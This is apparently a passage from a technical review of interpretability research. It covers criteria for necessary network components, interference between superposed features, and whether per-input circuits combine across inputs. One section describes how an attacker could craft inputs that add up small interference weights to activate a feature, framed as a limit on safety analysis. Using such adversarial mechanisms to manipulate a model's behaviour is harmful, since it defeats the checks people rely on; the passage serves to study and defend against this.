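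½h₁₁w₁² + ½h₂₂w₂² + h₁₂w₁w₂

where the h terms are second derivatives of the loss. If w₁ = w₂ = 1, h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 1 and h₁₂ = −1, removing either weight costs 0.5 but removing both costs nothing. The same formula can miss duplicates, because it relies on small changes around the intact network. In the duplicates example above, a small change to a or b leaves the output at 1, so the estimate would be zero even for removing both.

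### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a stricter rule for which parts count as unneeded on a given input. The network must give the same output whether all, none or any selection of the unneeded parts are removed. The rule also covers partial removal, so each unneeded part may have any strength from zero to full.

This means that both members of a cancelling pair count as needed. In the XOR network, v1 to v5 are needed under this rule and v6 is not. If K left out v2, the circuit would have to work both with and without v2, but adding v2 flips the output whenever x1 is 1. The same argument applies to the other four. The rule therefore gives one answer where the four definitions of minimality gave several, but it keeps five components when one could be enough.

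The rule doesn't determine which of two duplicates, a and b, to keep. Keeping either one and discarding the other satisfies it. The same is true of a part and its silent backup, so finding out which of them produced the answer also requires looking at activity in the intact network.

The main benefit of the stricter rule is that a verdict no longer depends on a lucky choice of what to remove. Drori's search found a circuit for a nonsense task because it could pick the exact removals that produced the desired answer. Under the stricter rule, removing any other selection of the discarded parts would have to produce that answer too. Unneeded parts can also be removed in any order, or only some of them removed, without changing the answer.

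A network of realistic size has too many combinations of units to check them all. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, about 9,770 live subcomponents are unneeded at an average position in the text. Even if each one is either kept or removed entirely, there are roughly 10²⁹⁴⁰ possible combinations. Testing only pairs would take about 48 million runs per position. The researchers therefore rely on the random and adversarial ablations described earlier.

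Full robustness might be the wrong goal even with unlimited computing power because, as Bushnaq and colleagues say, an optimiser can exploit negligible effects that normally cancel. The corrections between neighbouring layers raise a similar difficulty. If one layer writes something and the next erases it, the strict rule counts both steps as needed, because removing only one would change the output. The shortest explanation of the answer could leave out both steps, but an account of what the network actually computed should include them.

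## Whether a connection that has an effect also helps

Most of the removal tests described so far measure a damaged network against the intact network's output. But that output can be wrong, and the connection being removed may be one of the reasons. To find out whether a connection helps, a researcher has to measure the loss with and without it. The most detailed work of this kind concerns virtual weights, the direct effects of one feature on another, because a network that stores many features in little space ends up with virtual weights that make it perform worse.

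### Why shared space creates unwanted connections

Suppose one layer stores feature j by adding a vector d_j to a list of m numbers, and a later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product of that list with a vector e_i. The virtual weight from j to i is then

U_ij = e_i · d_j

This number is the same for every input. With n features in each layer, there are n² virtual weights, but the network produces them from only 2nm adjustable numbers. If n is much larger than m, the network can't set each virtual weight separately.

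Suppose a network has to pass 100 features through 20 numbers and recover each one. Ideally, the weight from each feature to itself would be 1, and the other 9,900 weights, which make features interfere with one another, would be 0. If the network stores and reads each feature along the same direction, of length 1, the weights from features to themselves are 1. But the matrix of weights has rank at most 20 and its diagonal sums to 100, so its squared entries must sum to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100 of this. The squares of the other 9,900 weights therefore sum to at least 400, which makes their root-mean-square size at least √(400/9,900), or about 0.2. Training can influence which features interfere with one another, but it can't bring all of those weights to zero.

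### A toy model in which the right weights are known

Olah and colleagues trained a network with these dimensions in which each feature was present 2 percent of the time. They stopped training early because the weights at that point looked more like those of the small language model that had first made them suspect interference. They used this toy model to compare two definitions.

One definition compares each weight with its ideal value, the value it would have in a larger network with room for every feature. Interference is the difference:

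interference = observed weight − ideal weight

The other definition uses the loss L:

ΔL(U_ij) = L(without U_ij) − L(with U_ij)

The loss definition counts a weight as real if removing it raises the loss, and as interference if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference. Comparing a weight with an ideal instead splits it into its ideal value and interference. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.8, the comparison finds interference of −0.2, while the loss definition counts the whole weight as real.

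The definitions agree about the −0.5 weights in the three-feature triangle described earlier. Their ideal value is 0, and removing one lowers the loss, because it has an effect only when features occur together and that effect is always harmful.

Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random start and on different random data. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Researchers had seen a similar pattern when they compared the weights of two language models, which is some evidence that those models contain interference too.

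But agreement between two training runs is not a reliable test. When Olah and colleagues looked for a more realistic toy model, some settings led both networks to the same arrangement of features, and others led to two very different arrangements. If the arrangements are the same, even the interference would match.

They wanted a harder model because real and interference weights in the first one differ in size, so discarding the small weights would be enough. In language models the two kinds overlap. The harder network has to squeeze 128 features through 16 dimensions and compute

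y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where x is the list of features, A is a fixed matrix of mostly zeros and v is a constant of −0.1. The matrix has eight blocks of 16 features, and about a tenth of the entries within each block are nonzero. Since A is known, anyone can check which virtual weights ought to exist. In this model, some interference weights are as large as real ones.

Training can even leave a weight large when the features it connects never occur together, because the weight then never matters. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features and never presented features from both sets at once. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative.

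### Cheap ways to find interference

Computing ΔL for every virtual weight of a large model is impractical, because ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections and each would need its own removal test. Olah and colleagues therefore tested four scores that take less computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for these scores, where 1(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

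| Score | Formula | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | U_ij | A large weight |
| Expected residual attribution | U_ij · E[x_j · 1(y_i > 0)] | A large average contribution while the target is active |
| Target-weighted attribution | U_ij · E[x_j · y_i] / E[y_i] | Large contributions when the target is strongly active |
| Frequency | E[1(x_j > 0) · 1(y_i > 0)] | Source and target often active together |

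Expected residual attribution gives a weight of 1 a score of 0 if the features it connects never occur together. It gives a weight of 0.1 a score of 0.01 if the source has a value of 1 in a tenth of inputs and the target is active each time. Ranking the smaller weight higher is usually right, but the score fails to detect inhibition. If a strong negative weight keeps its target inactive whenever its source is active, the score is zero, even though removing the weight could activate the target.

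Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and checked how well each score could be used to find such weights. They argue that the number of real weights found matters less than how much those weights lower the loss, since some are far more important than others. The scores looked much more promising when judged that way.

Arora and colleagues rebuilt the harder model, but this time they kept the matrix that compresses the features fixed during training. They also tried a method that learns a score for each weight. At every step, it picks at random how many weights to keep, suppresses the weights with the lowest scores, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This method and an older one based on gradients were both much better at finding the weights that belong to A than the four scores that take little compute.

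They also removed the lowest-scoring weights together, since weights can interact. Removing some of these weights brought the loss below that of the intact network. This is direct evidence that interference was making the network worse, and it doesn't depend on adding up the results of separate removals. But the original network can't be changed in the same way, because its 16 dimensions limit its matrix of virtual weights to rank 16 or lower.

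### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

The researchers chose the features in the toy models, but in real language models they must first find them, and no one knows the ideal weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), therefore uses the loss definition, on a transformer small enough to measure very thoroughly.

The model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 feed-forward units and 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and takes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They left out normalisation so that each direct path through the model would be a fixed product of matrices.

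To avoid judging feed-forward units that each have several functions, the researchers trained a *transcoder*, a substitute that reproduces the units' combined output using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. They added the transcoder's error back as a separate correction. They then multiplied out the matrices between every source and target. A source can be one of the 4,096 tokens, one of the 1,024 positions or one of the features, and a target can be a feature, a logit or an attention score.

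| Source → target | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position → logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Current token or position → feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Feature → logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Attended token or position → logit | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Attended token or position → feature | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Pair of tokens or positions → attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
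| Total | | 331,350,016 |

The expanded model computes the same function as the original, with more than 100 times as many weights.

### Effectiveness

Turner, Wu and Batson measure a weight's effectiveness, the size of its effect on the predictions, as follows. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits on a given input, and p the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

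effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the amounts in a, counting each token in proportion to its probability. If a weight added the same amount to every logit, the variance would be zero, which is correct because the probabilities wouldn't change.

The formula estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. It relies on curvature, as Optimal Brain Damage does. For a weight w that feeds a single logit, it simplifies to

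effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

Here s is the source's activation and p is the probability of the target token. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.1, its effectiveness on that input is ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.18. The exact divergence is 0.11, because the estimate is accurate only for small changes. If the token's probability is 0.0001, the same addition has an effectiveness of about 0.0002, which is about 900 times smaller. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the rest of the model gives its target a very low probability.

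For each weight that feeds a feature, the researchers recompute the feature's activation without that weight. This catches cases that expected residual attribution misses, where removing the weight would switch on a silent feature.

### Helpfulness

Helpfulness, the average rise in the loss after removal, has an exact formula for a weight that feeds a single logit. The loss on one token is −ln p_t, where p_t is the probability of the token that actually comes next. Removing the weight lowers its target's logit by sw. The target's probability falls, and the probabilities of all other tokens rise by a factor of 1/r, where

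r = 1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))

If the target is the wrong token, the loss changes by ln r, which is negative when sw is positive. If the target is the right token, the loss changes by sw + ln r. Averaging over the text gives

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(target is right)]

Take again a weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.1. Then r = 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.135) = 0.914, and ln r = −0.09. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09 whenever the token is wrong and raises it by 1.91 whenever the token is right. If the token is right in a share q of such cases, the average is

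1.91q − 0.09(1 − q) = 2q − 0.09

The weight therefore helps if the token is right more than about 4.5 percent of the time. That threshold lies between the probabilities the model gives the token with the weight (10 percent) and without it (1.5 percent).

Near the threshold, a few cases can change whether the weight helps or hurts overall. The weight is slightly helpful if the token is right in 50 of 1,000 cases and slightly harmful if it is right in 40. The result also depends on the mix of text. Suppose the token is right in 10 percent of cases in computer code and 1 percent in ordinary prose. The weight then helps by an average of 0.11 on code and hurts by an average of 0.07 on prose, so it helps overall only if code makes up more than about 39 percent of the cases.

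Turner, Wu and Batson found that even a weight that clearly helped on average often helped on some batches of 16,384 tokens and hurt on others. They therefore used a billion tokens to estimate how helpful each weight in a random sample was.

The formula also shows that a weight can be harmful, meaning that removing it lowers the expected loss, only if the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies on some input. Such mismatches are to be expected in a model with too little space for everything it has learned. If the token in the example is right exactly 10 percent of the time, as the model predicts, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.11 on average.

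### From "IN" to "utions"

The training text includes some academic titles in capitals, and the small model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

For this weight, the right-answer term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero, leaving only the harmful term. Whenever the weight changes a prediction on the training text, it makes the prediction worse. Most judgments of helpfulness average gains and losses, but this one holds for every training example. Turner, Wu and Batson see no reason for the weight to be large if training could have set each virtual weight directly, so they attribute its size to shared space.

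The weight does little harm because other paths push "utions" down. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which often follow "IN" in capitalised words.

No single path explains the right prediction, either. "E" wins because all three paths give it a fairly high score, but each path gives its highest score to a wrong token: "Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" for the attention path, and "ATION" for the feed-forward path. Looking only at the strongest connection in each path would miss how the model gets the right answer.

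Large weights aren't always misleading. One feature in the model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters, which makes sense. But another feature, which responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, has large weights to Arabic tokens. Ranking by effectiveness moves these tokens down, though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

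A third feature is active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positions also affect the feature through attention, and these two inputs nearly cancel out, so position has little net effect. The feature's most effective weights include strongly negative ones from other whitespace tokens and a weak positive one from the line-break token. The negative weights help by keeping the feature inactive on other whitespace unless it gets much more input from attention than it needs on a line break.

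### How many of the weights help

To see whether this holds across the whole model, Turner, Wu and Batson sampled 1,111 weights across the full range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, because correcting a harmful weight during training reduces the loss much more when the weight has a large effect.

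The researchers removed virtual weights in order, starting with those that had the least effect, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45 percent raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats (units of natural logarithm). Removing 70 percent raised it by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the right token by about 1 percent. Removing 85 percent raised it by about 0.07 nats, which lowers that probability by about 7 percent. Ranking the weights by size instead raised the loss much more at every level. When only 1 percent of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, performance was poor even when they were ranked by effect.

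In a random sample of 7,765 weights, on average 47.6 percent were helpful, 12.7 percent were dead and the remaining 40 percent or so were harmful. Many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the weights were helpful even when the researchers counted only statistically reliable effects.

The share of dead weights depends on how it is measured. Over 537 million tokens, 15.9 million of the 331 million weights (4.8 percent) had an effectiveness of exactly zero, compared with 12.7 percent of the 7,765 weights sampled to measure helpfulness. The difference is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. Too little text is also unlikely to explain it, since the researchers used more text to measure helpfulness, and more text gives a weight more chances to have an effect.

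Rounding may explain at least part of the gap. Suppose the target's probability is one in a billion. The effectiveness formula multiplies by that probability, giving a tiny result. The helpfulness formula subtracts an even smaller number from 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the difference to exactly 1, whose logarithm is zero. The two scores also handle attention differently, because the effectiveness score relies on several approximations there.

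Neither figure shows that a weight is irrelevant for every input. The model gives every token a nonzero probability, so, rounding aside, a nonzero weight into a logit can have zero effectiveness only if its source was inactive throughout the sample. If the source represents a token, that token never appeared in the sample. Text containing it would make the weight effective, if only slightly.

Helpfulness is also unevenly distributed. 2.43 percent of the weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness of the helpful weights, and 13.6 percent account for 99 percent. There are almost as many harmful weights as helpful ones, but together they do about a thirteenth as much harm as the helpful ones do good.

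A rough estimate for all 331 million weights comes from scaling up the sample's totals and assuming that the effects of separate removals add up. On that assumption, the helpful weights lower the loss by about 6.1 nats and the harmful ones raise it by about 0.5. Keeping only the most helpful 2.43 percent would then lose 0.6 nats of help and recover nearly 0.5 by removing the harmful weights, so removing over 97 percent of the weights would raise the loss by only roughly 0.1 nats. But removals interact, and nobody has tested this, because computing the helpfulness of every weight takes a lot of compute even for this tiny model.

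### Would different features give a simpler picture?

Removing interference did not leave the small set of weights, readable like a program, that Turner, Wu and Batson had hoped for. Even 2.43 percent of the virtual weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and keeping every helpful weight would mean keeping more than 150 million. They doubt that a better score would make much difference, because there are already so many helpful weights.

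They suspect instead that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong parts for describing the model. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 others can begin one. Describing how the first group promotes the second takes a million token-to-token weights, all of which may be helpful. If the description includes a feature for "a word has just ended", it needs only 1,000 weights into the feature and 1,000 out of it, so a computation that looked dense now looks sparse. This argument is plausible, and it extends the third view from units to features, but no one has yet found a description that makes the small model sparse.

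The study has other limits. Some transcoder features still respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. The measurements take too much compute to run on the largest models. Weights range smoothly from ineffective to effective, so there is no natural cutoff between the two.

We also can't delete just one virtual weight from the original model, as the three-feature triangle showed. Changing the one from "IN" to "utions" means changing how the model stores "IN" or how it reads "utions", and either change affects thousands of other virtual weights. A harmful virtual weight may therefore be a side effect of many helpful ones. Gao and colleagues try to avoid the problem by keeping most weights at zero during training, but they report that such models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

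### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues, whose network used "December" to help it recover "Christmas", also explain why training can favour such sharing. Suppose a network stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number and recovers each as

output 1 = output 2 = ½(feature 1 + feature 2)

When both features are present, both outputs are correct, and half of each output comes from the other feature. The squared lengths of the two storage directions add up to 1, compared with 2 if each feature had its own direction of length 1. A penalty on large weights therefore favours sharing a direction.

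Removing the virtual weight from feature 2 to output 1 raises that output's squared error by 0.25 when both features are present and lowers it by 0.25 when only feature 2 is. The weight therefore helps if feature 2 occurs with feature 1 more often than without it. The weight is ½ either way, so whether it helps depends entirely on the data. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes the same point more generally. It defines effective interference by combining the angles between features with how the features are used across the data, and finds that angles alone miss some of the interactions in language models.

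### Can safety researchers ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think that researchers checking whether a model's aims are safe can probably concentrate on its real weights, since interference is essentially noise that training did not favour. They aren't fully convinced and say that the idea needs serious scrutiny. They suspect that the answer may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole model rather than its behaviour on one input at a time.

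The main reason for doubt is that effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over ordinary text, while an attacker can choose the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker could use interference, the small unwanted signals that features send to one another. A network can suppress these signals with a negative bias, but only while their total stays small. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 0.3, and 100 other features each have a virtual weight of 0.05 to it. If no more than five of them are normally present at once, each with a value of 1, they contribute at most 0.25 and the feature stays inactive. If an attacker slightly alters the input so that all 100 have a value of 0.1, they contribute 0.5 and activate the feature.

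Removing any of these 100 weights would change nothing on ordinary inputs, so a researcher would class them all as irrelevant. But the real model is vulnerable to this attack, while the simplified model without those weights would be immune to it.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports the mechanism with experiments on toy models and image classifiers. It reports that attacks exploit interference in both, and that the arrangement of features helps to predict which classes are vulnerable and whether an attack on one network will work on another. The experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary, and other weaknesses may matter more in other models. Even so, anyone who wants to rule out bad behaviour on every input has to analyse the interference weights too, however little they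 matter on average.

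## Whether verdicts on single inputs add up to a verdict on the network

Verdicts on single inputs are easy to combine when they concern one unit. If removing the unit changes nothing on any input in a domain, the unit is by definition irrelevant for every input in that domain. Verdicts are harder to combine when researchers find a separate circuit for each input, because each circuit is a verdict on many parts at once. The circuit for one input leaves out a certain combination of parts, and the circuit for the next input may leave out only some of them.

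### Union, intersection and average

Suppose an output unit adds up the contributions of five connections, a to e. The table shows each connection's contribution on three inputs. The average size ignores minus signs, so it is also the average amount by which cutting that connection alone changes the output.

| Connection | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
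| b | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| e | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The outputs are 8, 4 and 3. Here, an input's circuit is the smallest set of connections that reproduces its output exactly. The circuit is {a, b} for input 1, {a, c, d} for input 2 and {a, c} for input 3. The next table shows what happens when an engineer combines these verdicts by various rules and cuts the connections that the combined verdict leaves out.

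| Rule | Connections kept | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Output on input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | a, b, c, d, e | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Union (in any circuit) | a, b, c, d | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Majority (in at least two circuits) | a, c | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Intersection (in all circuits) | a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two largest averages | a, b | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The intersection contains only what every input needs. This is useful for finding a common mechanism, but here the intersection gives the wrong output on all three inputs. The average measures how much a connection matters over the whole set. Here it ranks a and b equally, although every input needs a and only one needs b.

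Even the union of the three circuits fails on input 1, though it is the natural choice for an engineer who wants the pruned network to work on all three inputs. On input 1, d adds 1 and e subtracts 1, so the smallest circuit leaves out both. The circuit for input 2 must include d, so the union contains d without e, and the output on input 1 becomes 9. Adding e would correct this, although none of the three circuits contains it.

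The union and the intersection also depend on how many inputs there are. If every input needs a certain connection but the search for circuits misses it one time in a thousand, the chance that it appears in all of 1,000 circuits is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the search wrongly includes a useless connection one time in a thousand, that connection has about a 63 percent chance of ending up in the union. With enough inputs, rare errors can empty the intersection and fill the union, while the average barely changes.

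The union fails in real networks too. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, pruned the speech model HuBERT separately for each of 39 English vowels and consonants, producing 39 circuits that each detect one sound. The union of two vowel circuits told the vowels apart much less well than the two circuits did when run separately, partly because a connection can be crucial to one circuit and harmful to the other. They then rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix at a time, keeping a merge only if every circuit still detected its own sound almost as well as before. Merged this way, the circuits for all 15 vowels shared parts and reached 81.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.3 percent for separate circuits.

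Averaging has a different weakness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show with Llama 3.1 8B. They score the model's *edges*, the links along which attention heads and feed-forward layers pass on their outputs, and average the scores over a set of examples. The circuit is the 5 percent of edges with the highest averages. Its *faithfulness* is

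f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one, G is the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with every edge ablated. If the leads are 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 with everything ablated, f is 3/4.

The researchers found one circuit for addition problems, one for questions about which object is in which box, and one for an equal mixture of the two.

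| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the circuit for the mixture works on both. Of its edges, 28 percent belong to both single-task circuits, 15 percent only to the one for addition, 55 percent only to the one for boxes and 2 percent to neither. So a faithful circuit for a set of examples does not prove that the model processes them all in the same way.

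### How much circuits differ between inputs

Even the wording of a sentence can change the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The book on the table". For each of 1,000 sentences, they scored every edge by its conductance (Dhamdhere et al.) and took the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. The sentence templates fell into two groups that shared almost no circuit edges with each other, though circuits within each group had many in common. Circuits also varied with the template in a second model, Pythia-160M, and on two other tasks.

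Wu and colleagues conclude that no one may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because there is no limit to the number of templates. Most of their evidence concerns how much circuits overlap, which doesn't show whether a circuit from one group would work on the other. But in one example, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

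Training with sparse weights didn't clearly solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues tested the models of Gao and colleagues, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the sparser models may have used the same parts for more purposes.

Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain. The table shows the combined results for three models.

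| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object in a box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Choosing the right name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred both ways in fewer than a third of the pairs, though three quarters of all the pairs come from the questions about boxes. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A one-way transfer may mean the model handles the harder variant with the same mechanism plus something extra. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms.

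Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. The median overlap (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

Any count of distinct circuits also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 kinds by the number of digits in each number, and measured the average effect of removing each edge of Gemma 2 2B. When Sun treated two kinds of problem as equivalent if their edge rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, there were about five families, but lowering the threshold to 0.4 left only one. The differences may matter, because the model's accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number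 came second instead of first.

### Whole components and single neurons

The level of detail changes the result even more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) and once with single feed-forward neurons, each time keeping the top 10 percent by a gradient-based score. For each task, they then collected the parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits.

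This common set covered a median of 88.6 percent of a single example's circuit with whole components, but only 3.9 percent with neurons. When a part had to appear in every circuit to be included, the components' coverage fell to an average of 38.5 percent. The neurons' coverage was effectively zero well before the requirement became that strict.

Li and Subramani also tested whether each common set was specific to its task. They removed the set and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from removing the other tasks' sets. For whole components the difference was 0.7 percentage points, so a task's own set was hardly more important to it than the other tasks' sets were on average. For neurons the difference was 29.4 points.

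In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the common sets of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. This doesn't show that every input needs all the neurons in those layers. Every input may need a layer but only a few of its neurons, and a different few each time, as with the feed-forward edges that Kervadec and colleagues traced.

The few neurons that recur also matter. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half of the model's original accuracy. Li and Subramani obtained similar results for learned features in Gemma 2 2B, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

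Even a component that appears in every circuit may do different things on different inputs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) found circuits for individual prompts on a task that requires choosing the right name. The circuits formed clusters, and attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. Across four languages, the model reused components, but the signals were often specific to one language.

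### Different circuits that do the same work

Some of this variety may come from the circuit search rather than the model. When either of two connections, p and q, is enough, a search that removes parts one at a time keeps only one. If slightly different measurements lead it to keep q on input 1 and p on input 2, each connection looks specific to one input, although either would work for both. Comparing the two circuits can't reveal this, but a transfer test, which runs each circuit on the other input, can, because both circuits still work.

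Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives. They found a circuit in GPT-2 for choosing the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, which is 4.1 percent of the edges in either circuit. Each chooses the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. As the researchers collected 20 good circuits for this task, the circuits' union kept growing and their intersection kept shrinking.

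They believe the model uses many overlapping mechanisms in normal operation. Their experiment shows only that many subsets of the model can do the task, and Drori's search, described earlier, assembled a working circuit for a task the model doesn't do at all. Another of their results shows that a circuit's success in isolation can mean little. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model was right only 46 percent of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges and some 30,000 others. Either the 96 missing edges, which the two circuits share, matter a great deal or the extra edges interfere.

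Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that differ between inputs also do different work. In their word-copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a fifth condition with a natural mixture. Within a condition, all prompts have the same form, and only the choice of words changes.

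The study used five Pythia models and repeated the search three times per condition with new words, which gave 75 circuits. The search tests edges one by one and discards those whose removal barely changes the prediction. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model), so the band affects which edges the search keeps.

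The researchers tested whether those edges serve only their own band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in just one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others.

| Model | Edges common to all five conditions (%) | Gain on the same condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 73.7 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
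| Pythia 160M | 50.7 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 36.4 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 38.9 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 27.2 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The edges supposedly specific to one condition helped the other conditions almost as much. Adding the same number of random edges produced a gain of at most 2.8 points. In the largest model, the circuits had the least in common, yet 97 percent of the gain carried over to the other conditions.

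The common edges alone kept 71 percent of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest. In all the models above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the common edges and a full circuit.

A simple model shows why the majority can succeed where the intersection fails. Suppose a computation has ten steps, two connections can each perform any given step, and every search keeps one of the two at random. The chance that five searches all keep the same connection for a given step is 1 in 16, so the intersection will probably lack a connection for nine or ten of the steps. But for each step, at least three of the five searches must keep the same connection, so the majority set contains a working connection for every step.

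Repeated searches support this explanation. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three searches on the same condition, but circuits from different searches worked equally well on each other's test prompts. About 90 percent of the edges that seemed specific to one condition appeared in only one of its three searches. Most of these edges also ranked near or below the cutoff on a separate measure of importance, so small differences between inputs could determine whether the search kept them.

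On single prompts, *CIRCUS* (2026) compares the edges that several pruning settings agree on with an equal number of the highest-scoring edges from the union of those settings' edges. The agreed edges matched the model's predictions more closely on 17 of 20 prompts.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test would have detected a real one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the models, copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on feed-forward layers. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped by 0.211 between the rules, compared with 0.789 between repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect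 separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

### Whether the studies conflict

The results agree on similar tasks. Continuing a repeated sequence is much like copying a word, and in that task all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred both ways. Wu and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues both studied verb agreement, but only Wu and colleagues changed the template. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one template and varied noun frequency, and again found that edges from one frequency band helped in the other bands almost as much as those bands' own edges. The two results are compatible if a model has different circuits for different sentence structures but uses one mechanism for rare and common words.

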